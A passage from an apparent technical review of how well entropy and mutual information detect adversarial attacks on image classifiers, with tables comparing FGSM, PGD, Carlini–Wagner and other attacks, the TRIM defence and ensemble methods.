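*Rectifying Adversarial Sample with Low Entropy Prior for Test-Time Defense* compared seven kinds of attack on handwritten digits, CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. Entropy tended to be lower for attacks that reached a higher loss. It was higher for weaker attacks such as DeepFool, which looks for the nearest decision boundary and so is unlikely to end far beyond it. Low entropy went with a low error rate on clean images, but on PGD images the error rate was high even where entropy was very low. All three datasets have at least ten classes, so a higher loss did not have to mean lower entropy.

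The paper uses the pattern to repair attacked images. It first alters an image to raise the entropy, which should move a confidently misclassified image back towards the boundary. It then alters the image again to lower the entropy, in the hope that it ends up in the right class. Adding these steps to an existing repair method raised one CIFAR-10 network's accuracy under PGD from 51% to 62%, while its accuracy on clean images fell from 84% to 79%.

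The repair method also leaves an image unchanged if its entropy is below the clean average and it does well on an auxiliary task, such as getting the same prediction after a rotation. Given the paper's findings, a strong attack would usually meet the entropy condition, so detecting it depends mostly on the auxiliary task.

Schweighofer, Aichberger and colleagues (2024) made a better controlled comparison of FGSM and PGD in *On Information-Theoretic Measures of Predictive Uncertainty*. They trained ensembles of ten networks on four small-image datasets and attacked one network from each ensemble, with a limit of 8/255 for both attacks. The clean group contained only images that the network had labelled correctly, and the attacked group contained only altered versions that fooled it, so neither failed attacks nor natural mistakes could explain the result.

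| Attack | Entropy of the attacked network | Entropy of the ensemble's average prediction |
| --- | --- | --- |
| FGSM | Higher than for clean images | Higher, by a larger amount |
| PGD | Lower than for clean images | Slightly higher |

Both rows used the same networks and the same limit, and differed only in the attack method. This is strong evidence against any general claim that attacks raise entropy, or that they lower it. It also matches the margin argument, since PGD's extra steps should push inputs further past the boundary.

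The ensemble behaves this way because its average prediction can be uncertain even when none of its networks is. Suppose PGD makes the attacked network almost certain of a wrong class while the other nine remain almost certain of the right one. Each network's entropy is near zero, but the average prediction gives the right class a probability of about 0.9 and the wrong class about 0.1, for an entropy of about 0.33.

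Schweighofer and colleagues expected similar results from attacking the average prediction directly, because attacks transfer well between networks of similar design. That seems doubtful for entropy, because an attacker who targets the average can push it well past the decision boundary, to a confident wrong prediction with low entropy. When Smith and Gal attacked averaged dropout predictions this way, the attacked images usually had lower entropy than the clean ones.

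Schweighofer and colleagues also tried reversing the rule for PGD, flagging images with low entropy. The attacked network's own entropy then did better than every other measure in the study. They didn't recommend this as a defence, because it relied on knowing that the attack had made the network very confident. An attacker could add a constraint that keeps the entropy close to its original value.

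### Flagging both ends

If entropy can move either way, a defender might flag values that are unusually high or unusually low. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) built a defence called TRIM on this idea in *Adversarially Robust AI-Generated Image Detection for Free*. TRIM protects classifiers that tell real photographs from AI-generated images. These classifiers have only two classes, so the curve for H(m) applies to them exactly.

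Zhang and colleagues found that successful white-box attacks tended to produce low entropy and successful black-box attacks often produced high entropy. The white-box attacks were multi-step relatives of FGSM and PGD. The black-box attacks were Pixle, which rearranges pixels, and Square, which makes random changes to square patches and keeps those that help. They suggest that an attacker with gradients can suppress the true class confidently, while an attacker without gradients only manages to push images towards the decision boundary.

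The point at which an attack stops may matter as much as what the attacker knows. Trial-and-error attacks often stop as soon as the label changes, and the text attacks that Yin and colleagues studied were much harder to detect when they continued past that point. Pixle and Square also do not represent all black-box attacks. A transferred PGD attack, for example, uses gradients throughout.

TRIM accepts an image's predicted label only if the entropy lies between two thresholds, which Zhang and colleagues set by hand for each classifier. The last column below converts the thresholds into margins using the formula for H(m):

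| Classifier | Lowest entropy accepted | Highest entropy accepted | Size of margin accepted |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| UnivFD | 10⁻⁶ | 0.6 | 0.9 to 16.7 |
| CNNSpot | 10⁻¹⁵ | 0.1 | 3.9 to 38 |
| NPR | 10⁻²⁵ | 0.1 | 3.9 to 62 |

The lower thresholds differ by a factor of 10¹⁹, so a value that is suspiciously low for UnivFD is ordinary for NPR. Entropies this small also need careful arithmetic. If a program uses ordinary single precision and computes the smaller probability as one minus the larger, it gets exactly zero at margins above about 17 and can't distinguish between the entropies there.

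Entropy doesn't depend on which class is ahead, so the band accepts a wrong answer with an ordinary margin as readily as a right one. For UnivFD, any wrong answer with a margin between 0.9 and 16.7 passes. With a two-sided band, the defender doesn't have to guess whether an attack will raise or lower entropy, but attackers have a wide range to aim for.

When an image falls outside the band, TRIM reverses the predicted label. With two classes, this corrects the label of a detected attack but introduces an error if the image was flagged by mistake and already correctly labelled. For CNNSpot on GenImage, a collection of photographs and images from eight generators, the full defence gave 100% accuracy on PGD images but lowered accuracy on clean images from 95.5% to 89.6%. Accuracy was higher on the PGD images because the attack had moved their entropies to values that clean images rarely reach.

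Images inside the band go through a second test. TRIM applies some combination of blurring, random cropping and mirroring, runs the classifier again, and measures how much the output has changed using the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two probability distributions. If the output has changed too much, TRIM reverses the label. Li and colleagues' sliding-square detector relies on a similar weakness in attacked images. In their illustration, covering parts of a clean image hardly changed the prediction, while covering parts of the attacked version often cut the classifier's confidence sharply. An attacked image can therefore have a confident prediction that changes when the image is altered slightly.

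The two tests together gave an average accuracy of 92% across six attacks on one dataset and 84% on the other. Without a defence, none of the four classifiers averaged more than 17% on either dataset.

Zhang and colleagues then looked for attacks that would leave entropy in the normal range. One was PGD with its limit cut from 8/255 to 1/255, and the other was the Carlini–Wagner attack with no extra margin. These are the accuracies, averaged over the four classifiers and both datasets:

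| Attack | No defence | Entropy band alone | Band and second test |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| PGD at 1/255 | 0.2% | 24% | 79% |
| Carlini–Wagner, no extra margin | 8% | 25% | 81% |

Guessing would score 50%, so the entropy band alone was of little use against either attack. The PGD result matches the margin argument's prediction. A smaller budget still changed nearly every label, but many of the wrong answers had leads similar in size to those on clean images.

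The Carlini–Wagner result is harder to explain. An attack that stops at the boundary should leave entropy near 0.69, far above CNNSpot's upper threshold of 0.1. Yet with the entropy band alone, CNNSpot was right on only 4% of these images in one of the two datasets, so nearly all of them must have fallen inside the band. But in Pang and colleagues' tests on CIFAR-10, low confidence identified the standard Carlini–Wagner attack almost perfectly. One possible reason for the difference is the scale of the logits. CNNSpot's accepted margins run from 3.9 to 38, so the uncertain region is a thin strip on either side of the boundary, and a single step of the attack might cross it. If so, how well entropy detects an early-stopping attack depends on how steeply the classifier's scores change, as well as on how soon the attack stops.

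The second test accounts for most of TRIM's success here, and neither attack was designed to evade it. The figures of 79% and 81% are for attacks that get around the entropy band. An attacker who planned for both tests might do better.

### The same attack on two collections

The choice of clean images can also change the result. Däubener and Fischer (2020), in *Investigating maximum likelihood based training of infinite mixtures for uncertainty quantification*, ran the same experiment on MNIST, which contains handwritten digits, and Fashion-MNIST, which contains pictures of clothing. Both datasets have ten classes and the same small greyscale image format, and the networks had the same design.

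As with the Bayesian network in the speech experiments, each prediction is an average over random draws of the weights from a learned distribution, here 100 draws. Däubener and Fischer compared two ways of learning that distribution. Variational inference, the usual method, takes the logarithm of the probability each draw gives to the correct class and rewards a high average of these logarithms. Their alternative, a maximum-likelihood method, averages the probabilities before taking the logarithm.

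The order of averaging and taking the logarithm matters when draws disagree. If two draws give the correct class probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, the logarithm of the average is −0.69 and the average of the logarithms is −1.20. If both draws give 0.5, both values are −0.69. Variational inference averages the logarithms, so it penalises disagreement. The maximum-likelihood method averages first and lacks this penalty, which is probably why it produced networks whose draws varied more.

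Däubener and Fischer attacked both kinds of network with PGD at a limit of 0.25 and used the entropy of the averaged prediction to tell attacked images from clean ones. The AUROCs are means over ten training runs, and the counts of successful attacks come from one run:

| Images | Training method | AUROC, all images | AUROC, successful attacks and correctly labelled clean images | Successful attacks |
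| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MNIST | Maximum likelihood | 0.742 | 0.799 | 4,818 |
| MNIST | Variational | 0.697 | 0.699 | 9,042 |
| Fashion-MNIST | Maximum likelihood | 0.537 | 0.588 | 7,477 |
| Fashion-MNIST | Variational | 0.348 | 0.373 | 9,092 |

For the variational networks, attacked images usually had higher entropy than clean ones when they showed digits, but lower entropy when they showed clothes. Leaving out failed attacks and mislabelled clean images raised every score a little, but none crossed 0.5.

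Differences between the clean images probably explain much of the gap. The networks labelled about 97% of clean digits correctly but only about 86% of clean clothes, since a shirt can look like a coat. When a classifier is less certain about clean images, a smaller shift is enough to make it more certain of its wrong answers than it was about the clean images. In the two-class formula, m₀ is then small, so even a modest shift exceeds 2m₀.

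Within each collection, entropy worked better on the network that was harder to attack. More disagreement between draws also means noisier gradients, and the attacker in this test estimated each gradient from a single draw, so PGD may not have moved the inputs as far. When Däubener and Fischer let the attacker average gradients over 5 or 100 draws, accuracy under attack fell, most of all for the maximum-likelihood networks. They measured the entropy scores only against the single-draw attack, so the scores of 0.742 and 0.537 may make maximum-likelihood training look better than it is.

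Reinforcement learning raises the same doubt. In *Reinforcement Learning Disrupts Gradient-Based Adversarial Optimization*, training with it raised a small network's accuracy under PGD on CIFAR-10 from 5% to 56%, because the gradients were smaller and kept changing direction. Such networks may have high entropy under attack partly because PGD cannot easily move inputs far past the decision boundary. But adversarial images made on a conventionally trained network of the same design still cut accuracy substantially. Transferred attacks like this avoid the difficult gradients, so a network that has high entropy under a direct attack may not have it under a transferred one.

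## Why clean and attacked inputs overlap, and what the overlap costs

Even when an attack raises entropy on average, many attacked inputs still have entropies that are normal for clean ones. The overlap is the area the two entropy distributions share when each has a total area of one. It is 0 when they are separate and 1 when they are identical.

### Sources of overlap

Clean data has a long tail of high entropies. Some clean inputs are inherently ambiguous. *On the Robustness of Adversarial Training Against Uncertainty Attacks* (Ledda, Scodeller and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a handwritten "5" that could pass for an "S". A good classifier should give the two classes nearly equal probabilities, so the entropy will be near 0.69 nats, the same as for an attacked image that has just crossed a decision boundary. Other clean inputs have high entropy because they are noisy or belong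 to a kind that the classifier learned badly, and they include many of the clean inputs it misclassifies. Better training can shorten the part of the tail that comes from poor learning, but not the part that comes from ambiguous inputs.

Most clean inputs have entropy close to zero, at the other end of the range. Standard training minimises the cross-entropy loss, −log p_y, where p_y is the probability of the correct class. Raising that class's logit reduces the loss at a rate of 1 − p_y, which never reaches zero, so training keeps widening the margin on images that the network already labels correctly. Görnhardt, Bartels and colleagues (2026) note in *Adversarial Attack and Disturbance Detection by Hadamard-Coded Output Representations* that networks that label every pixel of an image predict most pixels with more than 98% confidence. With the 19 classes of a common street-scene dataset,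 such a pixel has an entropy of at most 0.16, out of a possible 2.94. An attack that produces a confident wrong label gives entropy in the same narrow range.

The order of inputs within that band can still help distinguish attacked inputs from clean ones. Kalita and Singh found that PGD images were almost always more confident than clean ones. Stretching the scale, for example by taking the logarithm of entropy, changes neither the AUROC nor the overlap. But the differences are tiny in absolute terms, and a value that is normal for one network can be suspicious for another, as the lower thresholds in TRIM showed.

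Attacked inputs also span the whole entropy range, since weaker attacks tend to leave higher entropy. *Rectifying Adversarial Sample with Low Entropy Prior for Test-Time Defense* found that PGD images with entropy above about 0.6 behaved more like clean ones, with error rates that rose with entropy. The paper attributes this to the attack having been weaker on those images.

A single attack of fixed strength can make clean and attacked entropies overlap completely. Suppose a two-class network has clean margins spread evenly between 2 and 6, and an attack lowers every margin by 8. The attacked margins are then spread evenly between −6 and −2. Every prediction is now wrong and almost every image's entropy has changed, but the two entropy distributions are identical because entropy doesn't depend on the sign of the margin.

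Finally, entropy doesn't show which classes share the probability. If a classifier splits its probability equally between cat and dog, the entropy is 0.69. An equal split between cat and lorry gives the same value, although it is a much stranger result for a clean photograph. Differently shaped distributions can also have the same entropy. With four classes, a 50:50 split between two of them has the same entropy, to two decimal places, as a probability of 0.81 for one class with the rest spread evenly. Pang and colleagues' non-ME measure recovers some of this information by using only the probabilities of the classes other than the most likely one.

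### How training moves both distributions

Label smoothing, a common training technique, takes a share α of the target probability away from the correct class and spreads it evenly over all K classes. With ten classes and α = 0.1, the target is 0.91 for the correct class and 0.01 for each of the others, and the entropy of this distribution is 0.50 nats. If a network matched these targets exactly, its entropies on clean inputs would be around 0.50, and a very confident attack would stand out because its entropy would be lower.

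Real networks don't fit all inputs equally well. Xia, Laurent and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Understanding Why Label Smoothing Degrades Selective Classification*, found that smoothing makes it harder to tell correct predictions from wrong ones. In the example above, smoothing lowers the target for the top class by 0.09 if that class is correct and raises it by 0.01 if it is wrong, so correct predictions lose more confidence than wrong ones. On ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, networks trained with smoothing could accept almost no images while keeping the error rate among accepted images at 1%. Normalising the logits after training largely reversed this effect. These tests used the highest class probability and looked only at mistakes on clean images, so they don't show how smoothing affects attacked inputs.

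Adversarial training adds attacked images with their correct labels to the training data. *Robust Models are less Over-Confident* (Grabinski, Gavrikov and colleagues, 2022) compared 71 adversarially trained networks with conventionally trained versions of the same designs. Under PGD, the conventional networks were on average more confident when they were wrong than when they were right. The adversarially trained networks were less confident in general, even on clean images, and their confidence was a better guide to their errors under PGD. Under the Square attack, which most of them had not been trained on, their confidence was about as poor a guide to their errors as that of the conventional networks.

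Ledda and colleagues explain part of the overlap. Adversarial training leaves a network less confident than the true class probabilities justify, and it narrows the range of entropies that an attacker can reach within a given limit ε. That makes the entropy more trustworthy but probably less useful for detection, because clean entropies are higher and a successful attack can't move an image's entropy as far from its starting value.

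A third way to change entropy is to divide all the logits by a number T, the temperature, before applying softmax. With two classes this changes every entropy but preserves their order, so the AUROC stays the same and only the threshold has to move. With more classes the order can change. For example, suppose a classifier with ten classes sees two images:

| Image | Lead of the top class | Entropy at T = 1 | Entropy at T = 2 |
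| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 4 over one rival, at least 30 over the rest | 0.09 | 0.37 |
| B | 8 over all nine rivals | 0.03 | 0.72 |

Image A is the less certain of the two at T = 1 and the more certain at T = 2, because a higher temperature gives more weight to the number of rival classes. *Cross-Entropy Is Load-Bearing* (2026) tested this effect on ten networks trained with cross-entropy. Raising the temperature to about 15 after training reduced the AUROC for distinguishing correct and incorrect predictions from 0.841 to 0.789.

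Temperature can also distort the attack. *Exploring the Impact of Temperature Scaling in Softmax for Classification* (2025) reports that training at a high temperature made networks much more robust to untargeted gradient attacks. However, a network can appear robust because its extreme confidence gives the attacker poor gradients. In *Extreme Miscalibration and the Illusion of Adversarial Robustness* (2024), recalibrating the temperature of overconfident models significantly reduced their robustness. If researchers measure entropy on such a model without recalibrating it, many of the attacks in their sample may have failed.

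The classifiers in *Reinforcement Learning Disrupts Gradient-Based Adversarial Optimization* show how hard it is to get from a change in entropy to a claim about detection. During training, the network guessed a class for each image. Half the time it guessed at random, and otherwise it sampled from its own probabilities. A correct guess made that class more likely in future, and a wrong guess had no effect. With ten classes, the chance of a correct guess is

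0.05 + 0.5 · p_y

On average, then, each update points in the same direction as under cross-entropy, but its size is multiplied by this chance. The multiplier is about 0.05 when the correct class has a probability of 0.01, and about 0.54 when that probability is 0.99. Hard images therefore get about a tenth of the weight of easy ones, which could leave more of their predictions uncertain and lengthen the clean tail. Accuracy on clean CIFAR-10 images was 88.5%, compared with 90.7% under ordinary training.

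The network's mean entropy was higher under attack, even when its label was wrong, but the same mean can come with different amounts of overlap. If the mean is 0.5, the attacked images could all have an entropy of 0.5, or half could be at 0 and half at 1. The second group would be much harder to separate from clean data.

The effect may also depend on the attack. The network's large gain in accuracy came in a PGD test that limited the Euclidean size of the change and followed the full gradient. When PGD used only the signs of the gradient and could change each pixel value by at most 8/255, the network kept 16% accuracy, compared with 13% for ordinary training. Under a stronger version of PGD that adjusts its own step size, the figures were 17% and 15%. The study gives no entropies for these attacks, which are the ones a defender would need to worry about.

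### From overlap to missed attacks and false alarms

The cost is easiest to calculate if both groups follow bell curves of equal width. Let clean scores have mean 0 and attacked scores mean d, both with a standard deviation of 1, and let Φ(x) be the share of a standard bell curve that lies below x. The difference between a random attacked score and a random clean one then has mean d and standard deviation √2, so

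AUROC = Φ(d / √2)

The curves cross halfway between the means, and the area they share consists of two equal tails:

overlap = 2Φ(−d / 2)

To allow a false positive rate of α, the defender puts the threshold at z, the value that a share 1 − α of clean scores stay below. The share of attacks caught is then

detection rate = Φ(d − z)

with z = 1.645 for a false positive rate of 5% and z = 2.326 for 1%.

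| AUROC | d | Overlap | Attacks caught at 5% false positives | Attacks caught at 1% false positives |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.70 | 0.74 | 0.71 | 18% | 6% |
| 0.80 | 1.19 | 0.55 | 32% | 13% |
| 0.90 | 1.81 | 0.36 | 57% | 30% |
| 0.95 | 2.33 | 0.24 | 75% | 50% |
| 0.99 | 3.29 | 0.10 | 95% | 83% |

An AUROC of 0.80 looks respectable, but at a false positive rate of 5% the detector misses two attacks in three.

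False alarms are a bigger problem when attacks are rare. Suppose a system receives 100,000 inputs and attackers have altered 100 of them. With an AUROC of 0.80 and a false positive rate of 5%, the detector catches 32 attacks and flags 4,995 clean inputs, so only 0.6% of its alarms are real. At a false positive rate of 1%, it catches 13 attacks and flags 999 clean inputs, so 1.3% of its alarms are real. Even if a detector caught every attack at the 5% rate, only 2% of its alarms would be real, because it would still flag 4,995 clean inputs.

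The defender can raise the threshold until half the alarms are real, but at an AUROC of 0.95 the detector then catches only about 7% of attacks. Alarms are much more reliable when attacks are common. If one input in ten is adversarial, 42% of alarms are real even at an AUROC of 0.80 and a false positive rate of 5%. The defender can also make a weak signal more useful by pooling many inputs.

Real clean entropies pile up near zero with a long right tail instead of following a bell curve, and the tail determines the false positive rate. Suppose 90% of clean inputs have almost no entropy, while the other 10% are hard inputs whose entropies are distributed exactly like those of attacked inputs. An attacked input then has higher entropy than every easy input and, on average, half of the hard ones, so the AUROC is 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.95. The overlap is 0.10, less than half of what bell curves give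 for the same AUROC. But a 5% false positive rate requires a threshold at the median entropy of the hard inputs, which catches 50% of attacks, compared with 75% for the bell curves. At a 1% false positive rate, the detector catches 10%, compared with 50% for the bell curves.

Skew can also help the defender. Suppose half the attacks stop at the decision boundary and have higher entropy than any clean input, while the other half go far beyond it and have lower entropy than any clean input. The AUROC is then 0.5, but an alarm for high entropy would catch half the attacks with no false alarms. When scores are skewed, the defender therefore has to measure the detection rate directly at a given false positive rate.

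### Entropy averaged over masked copies

The sliding-square detector that Li and colleagues proposed scores an image by its average entropy over all n positions of the square:

SMCE = (1/n) Σ_i (−Σ_k p_ik log₂ p_ik)

where p_ik is the probability of class k with the square in position i. The logarithm is to base 2, so the unit is the bit, which is 0.69 nats. The default threshold is 0.1 bits.

Li and colleagues took 1,800 clean test images from CIFAR-10, made 200 attacked images with each of nine attacks, and plotted the scores. The scores for BIM, PGD and the related attacks APGD and PIFGSM++ had distributions very similar to that of the clean images. The other five attacks were easier to distinguish from clean images. Li and colleagues suggest that some attacks replace enough of an image's original features with those of the new class that the wrong label remains after masking. They attribute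 high scores among clean images mainly to images that the classifier hadn't learned to label correctly.

They published no figures for the overlap, but their detection results allow an estimate. If two distributions cross only once, and the best threshold separates equal numbers of clean and attacked images with accuracy A, the overlap is 2(1 − A). The table uses their results for a 7-by-7-pixel square and a classifier with 96% accuracy. The false positive rates follow from the published precision and recall. Li and colleagues added a tenth attack, which changes a single pixel, to these tests.

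| Attack | Attacks caught | Clean images flagged | Accuracy | Estimated overlap |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| JSMA (changes a few influential pixels) | 97% | 5% | 96% | 0.08 |
| DeepFool | 95% | 15% | 90% | 0.20 |
| Pixle | 96% | 18% | 89% | 0.22 |
| FGSM | 93% | 22% | 85.5% | 0.29 |
| FFGSM (FGSM from a random start) | 86% | 22% | 82% | 0.36 |
| PIFGSM++ | 83% | 25% | 79% | 0.42 |
| PGD | 75% | 23% | 76% | 0.48 |
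| APGD | 82% | 32% | 75% | 0.50 |
| One-pixel | 77% | 30% | 73.5% | 0.53 |
| BIM | 81% | 56% | 62.5% | 0.75 |

These figures are probably optimistic. Li and colleagues picked the best threshold for each attack separately, which a defender who doesn't know the attack can't do, and the percentages are consistent with tests on only 100 clean and 100 attacked images. The false positive rates are also very high for practical use. If one input in 1,000 were attacked with JSMA, the easiest attack to detect, about 2% of alarms would be real.

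When Li and colleagues used a version of the same network with only 80.8% classification accuracy, average detection accuracy over the ten attacks fell from 81% to 65%. They explain that a weaker classifier is less confident about clean images, so clean scores rise into the range of the attacked ones. Classification accuracy doesn't fully explain the drop, though, since a different type of network with 81.3% classification accuracy averaged 73% detection accuracy.

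Li and colleagues compared their 76% detection accuracy on PGD with an accuracy of about 47% for adversarially trained networks. The first figure is the share of images correctly sorted into clean and attacked, while the second measures resistance to the attack, so the comparison is little help in judging which defence is better. A comparison with the entropy of the unmasked image would have been more useful, because it would have shown whether masking reduces the overlap at all.

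### Comparing inputs of similar entropy

Görnhardt and colleagues dealt with the clean tail differently, by finding a second signal that can tell two equally uncertain predictions apart. To get this signal, they had the network predict a string of bits instead of one score per class, and gave each class its own codeword. The codewords come from a Hadamard matrix, a grid of values arranged so that any two codewords differ in exactly half their bits. With four classes, they are 1111, 1010, 1100 and 1001.

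The network predicts each bit separately as a number between 0 and 1, so the bits can contradict one another. If the class probabilities are consistent with the bits, each bit equals the total probability of the classes that have a 1 in that position. When no list of probabilities satisfies this, the decoder chooses the closest valid list, and the remaining discrepancy is the error. Two predictions can then have the same entropy and very different errors:

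| Predicted bits | Decoded class probabilities | Entropy (nats) | Error |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1, 1/3, 1/3, 1/3 | 0, 1/3, 1/3, 1/3 | 1.10 | 0 |
| 1, 0, 0, 0 | 0, 1/3, 1/3, 1/3 | 1.10 | 1.0 |

The first network output fits an input that could equally well belong to any of three classes. The second output fits no class or mixture of classes.

An alarm for large errors would still flag clean images with many uncertain pixels, because errors tend to be larger where confidence is low. Görnhardt and colleagues found that FGSM left this relationship largely intact but raised the error at every level of entropy and confidence. They therefore trained a small network, on clean images only, to predict the 85th percentile of a pixel's error from its entropy and highest class probability. The image's score is the fraction of pixels whose error is above the predicted value. An uncertain clean pixel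 raises the score only if its error is large compared with those of similarly uncertain clean pixels.

They tested this quantile score on Cityscapes, a dataset of street scenes, with three attacks and two kinds of random noise at five strengths. The Metzen attack makes cars disappear by giving their pixels the label of a neighbouring class. These are the AUROCs with all strengths pooled:

| Disturbance | Entropy of an ordinary network | Quantile score |
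| --- | --- | --- |
| FGSM | 0.957 | 0.959 |
| PGD | 0.922 | 0.961 |
| Metzen | 0.450 | 0.759 |
| Gaussian noise | 0.629 | 0.685 |
| Salt-and-pepper noise | 0.621 | 0.644 |
| All together | 0.716 | 0.802 |

The biggest gain was on the Metzen attack, which changes only one class and leaves most of the scene unchanged. Plain entropy did slightly worse than guessing on this attack. For PGD, both scores improved between strengths 1 and 4 and got worse at 16, as we would expect if the strongest attacks push pixels well past the decision boundary.

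Matching pixels by entropy didn't always help. On BDD100K, another driving dataset, the average error without any matching had an overall AUROC of 0.703, while the quantile score had only 0.645. On ADE20K, which has 150 classes, plain entropy detected FGSM and PGD better and had a slightly higher overall AUROC. Görnhardt and colleagues suggest that predictions are more uncertain with so many classes, and the network was also less accurate to begin with. The method also requires retraining the network with the new output code, but afterwards it takes only one pass per image.

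The study also provides a check on the bell-curve formulas, since it reports detection rates at a false positive rate of 5% next to the AUROCs. For the quantile score on Cityscapes:

| Disturbance | AUROC | Detection rate from the formula | Measured detection rate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| FGSM | 0.959 | 79% | 79% |
| PGD | 0.961 | 80% | 83% |
| Metzen | 0.759 | 26% | 32% |
| Gaussian noise | 0.685 | 17% | 33% |
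| Salt-and-pepper noise | 0.644 | 13% | 30% |

The formula works well for FGSM and PGD but predicts only about half the measured rate for noise, probably because the noise strengths were pooled. The AUROC was 0.514 for the weakest Gaussian noise and 0.914 for the strongest, so the score could hardly distinguish some of the disturbed images from clean ones, while others stood out clearly. On BDD100K, where the published rates are for the average error, the formula predicted 12% for Gaussian noise against a measured 8%, and 35% for PGD against a measured 47%.

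## The case for measuring disagreement between models

Görnhardt and colleagues looked for their second signal in how a network encodes its output. A second signal could also come from the predictions of other models trained on the same data.

Ambiguous inputs, such as a "5" that could pass for an "S", cause aleatoric uncertainty, while gaps in what the model has learned cause epistemic uncertainty. Predictive entropy is the sum of the two. If attacked images are unfamiliar rather than ambiguous, a detector should ignore the aleatoric part, which produces many of the false alarms on clean data.

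Smith and Gal based this view on the hypothesis that natural images fill only a small region of the space of possible images, and that attacks push images out of it. Training data does little to constrain a network outside that region. Networks that fit the same data should therefore make similar predictions near the data, including similarly uncertain predictions for ambiguous images, and conflicting predictions further away.

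### Mutual information

Suppose T models each give class probabilities p_t for the same input, and let p̄ be the average of these lists. Mutual information is the entropy of the average minus the average of the entropies:

I = H(p̄) − (1/T) Σ_t H(p_t)

The subtracted term, the expected entropy, is the average uncertainty that would remain if we knew which model was right, so proponents read it as aleatoric. The difference, I, is how much we expect to learn about which model is right from the input's true label. When all the models make the same prediction, the label is no evidence for one over another, so I is zero.

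Writing out the logarithms gives an equivalent form:

I = (1/T) Σ_t KL(p_t ‖ p̄)

where KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence of one model's prediction from the average. No such divergence is negative and neither is any entropy, so mutual information always lies between 0 and H(p̄).

In theory, the average covers every setting of the weights, each counted according to how plausible it is given the training data. Nobody can compute that for a neural network, so Monte Carlo dropout and deep ensembles, which the speech experiments used, approximate it by treating each dropout pass or each separately trained network as one model. Ensembles take more computation to train. With only one run of an ordinary network, the mutual information is zero for every input.

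### Three two-class cases

| What the models predict | Entropy of the average | Expected entropy | Mutual information |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| All say (0.5, 0.5) | 0.69 | 0.69 | 0 |
| Half say (0.99, 0.01), half say (0.01, 0.99) | 0.69 | 0.06 | 0.64 |
| All say (0.01, 0.99), and the correct class has 0.01 | 0.06 | 0.06 | 0 |

Entropy is the same in the top row, where the models are all unsure, and the middle row, where they disagree, but mutual information differs between the two by almost the maximum possible. In the bottom row, an attack has fooled every model in the same way. Both scores are close to zero, so a detector using either would let the image through.

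How often that happens depends on how different the models are. *Predictive Uncertainty for Neural CAE Surrogates* (2026), a paper on networks that stand in for engineering simulations, warns that ensemble members with highly correlated solutions produce narrow uncertainty estimates even when their shared answer is inaccurate. This risk is greater with adversarial inputs, because attacks often transfer between networks of similar design.

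*Subjective Risk Decomposition* (2026) shows that the models' average divergence from any reference prediction equals their mutual information plus a "systematic gap", the divergence of p̄ from the reference. Mutual information leaves out this gap. In the bottom row, with (0.99, 0.01) as the reference, the gap is 4.5 nats and the mutual information is zero. A defender can't measure the gap without knowing the right answer.

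### Blended digits and confident holes

To test whether mutual information ignores ambiguity, Smith and Gal gradually turned one handwritten digit into another in two ways. The first blends the pixel values, which produces something like a double exposure that resembles no real digit. The second uses an autoencoder, a network that compresses images into a few numbers and rebuilds them. Moving through the space of these numbers, called the latent space, produces plausible digits that fall between two classes.

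Entropy rose along both paths wherever the class became ambiguous. Mutual information stayed roughly constant along the latent path and peaked in the middle of the pixel blend. The halfway points of 3,000 random pairs showed the same contrast. This is good evidence that mutual information can separate unfamiliar images from ambiguous ones, at least for digits. None of the images was adversarial, though, so the test doesn't show whether attacked images are unfamiliar in the same way.

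Smith and Gal then mapped the whole latent space, which they had limited to two dimensions, by decoding each point into an image and measuring a dropout network's uncertainty about it. Between the clusters of digits, entropy was high and mutual information low, as the argument predicts. Further out, the map had holes, regions where the decoded images were nonsense but the network was very confident. It labelled one meaningless shape a "2". Large regions far from any training data also had high entropy and low mutual information, although the disagreement view predicts high mutual information there.

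Smith and Gal's explanation is that dropout explores only the neighbourhood of one solution. The passes share most of their weights, so they can make the same mistake. When Smith and Gal pooled passes from several dropout networks trained from different starting points, some of the holes filled in. They suggested that attacks on dropout networks succeed by finding such holes.

### Cats and dogs

Digits are easy, so Smith and Gal repeated the comparison on photographs of cats and dogs. They took a network already trained on ImageNet and retrained only its last layers, with dropout there and nowhere else. The clean group contained both ordinary test photographs and copies with random Gaussian noise, so a detector could not score well simply by flagging any disturbance. These are the AUROCs at the smaller perturbation limit, ε = 5 on the 0–255 scale:

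| Attack | Entropy, dropout off | Entropy, 20 dropout passes | Mutual information, 20 passes | Labels changed (dropout network) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| FGSM | 0.439 | 0.426 | 0.557 | 56% |
| BIM | 0.322 | 0.071 | 0.728 | 90% |
| Momentum iterative method | 0.347 | 0.048 | 0.657 | 92% |

The momentum method is a multi-step attack that carries part of each step's direction into the next. At ε = 10, mutual information scored 0.708 for BIM and 0.661 for the momentum method, and its score for FGSM was again close to chance.

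Mutual information was the only score that ranked multi-step attacks above clean images. Smith and Gal concluded that many clean photographs were ambiguous to the network and that its predictions for the attacked ones were more confident. The noisy copies may have contributed to the high entropies in the clean group.

An AUROC of 0.728 is still modest. If the scores followed bell curves of equal width, a detector with that AUROC would catch about 22% of attacks at a false positive rate of 5%. For FGSM, the result is weaker than it looks in the table, because the AUROC falls to 0.497 once failed attacks are excluded. On BIM, a rule that flagged *low* entropy would have had an AUROC of 0.93. The advantage of mutual information is that the defender didn't have to guess whether to flag high or low scores, since its AUROC was at or above chance for every attack when all the images were counted.

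The design may also have kept mutual information low. All 20 passes shared the same convolutional layers, which turn the image into features, and differed only in how they classified those features. If an attack had made a cat's features look like a dog's, the passes' predictions would have differed little.

### How a smaller number can rank better

Smith and Gal argued that attacks push entropy down, and since mutual information can't exceed entropy, a very confident average prediction forces both to be low. It may then seem odd that mutual information ranked attacked images correctly while entropy ranked them backwards. But the limit applies to each image separately, whereas AUROC compares different images:

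| Image | What 20 passes predict | Entropy | Mutual information |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Clean, ambiguous | 10 say (0.75, 0.25), 10 say (0.65, 0.35) | 0.61 | 0.006 |
| Attacked | 19 say (0.01, 0.99), 1 says (0.99, 0.01) | 0.22 | 0.17 |

The clean image has nearly three times the entropy of the attacked one, but almost all of the clean image's entropy is expected entropy. Only one of the attacked image's 20 passes differs from the rest, but that is enough to give it the higher mutual information.

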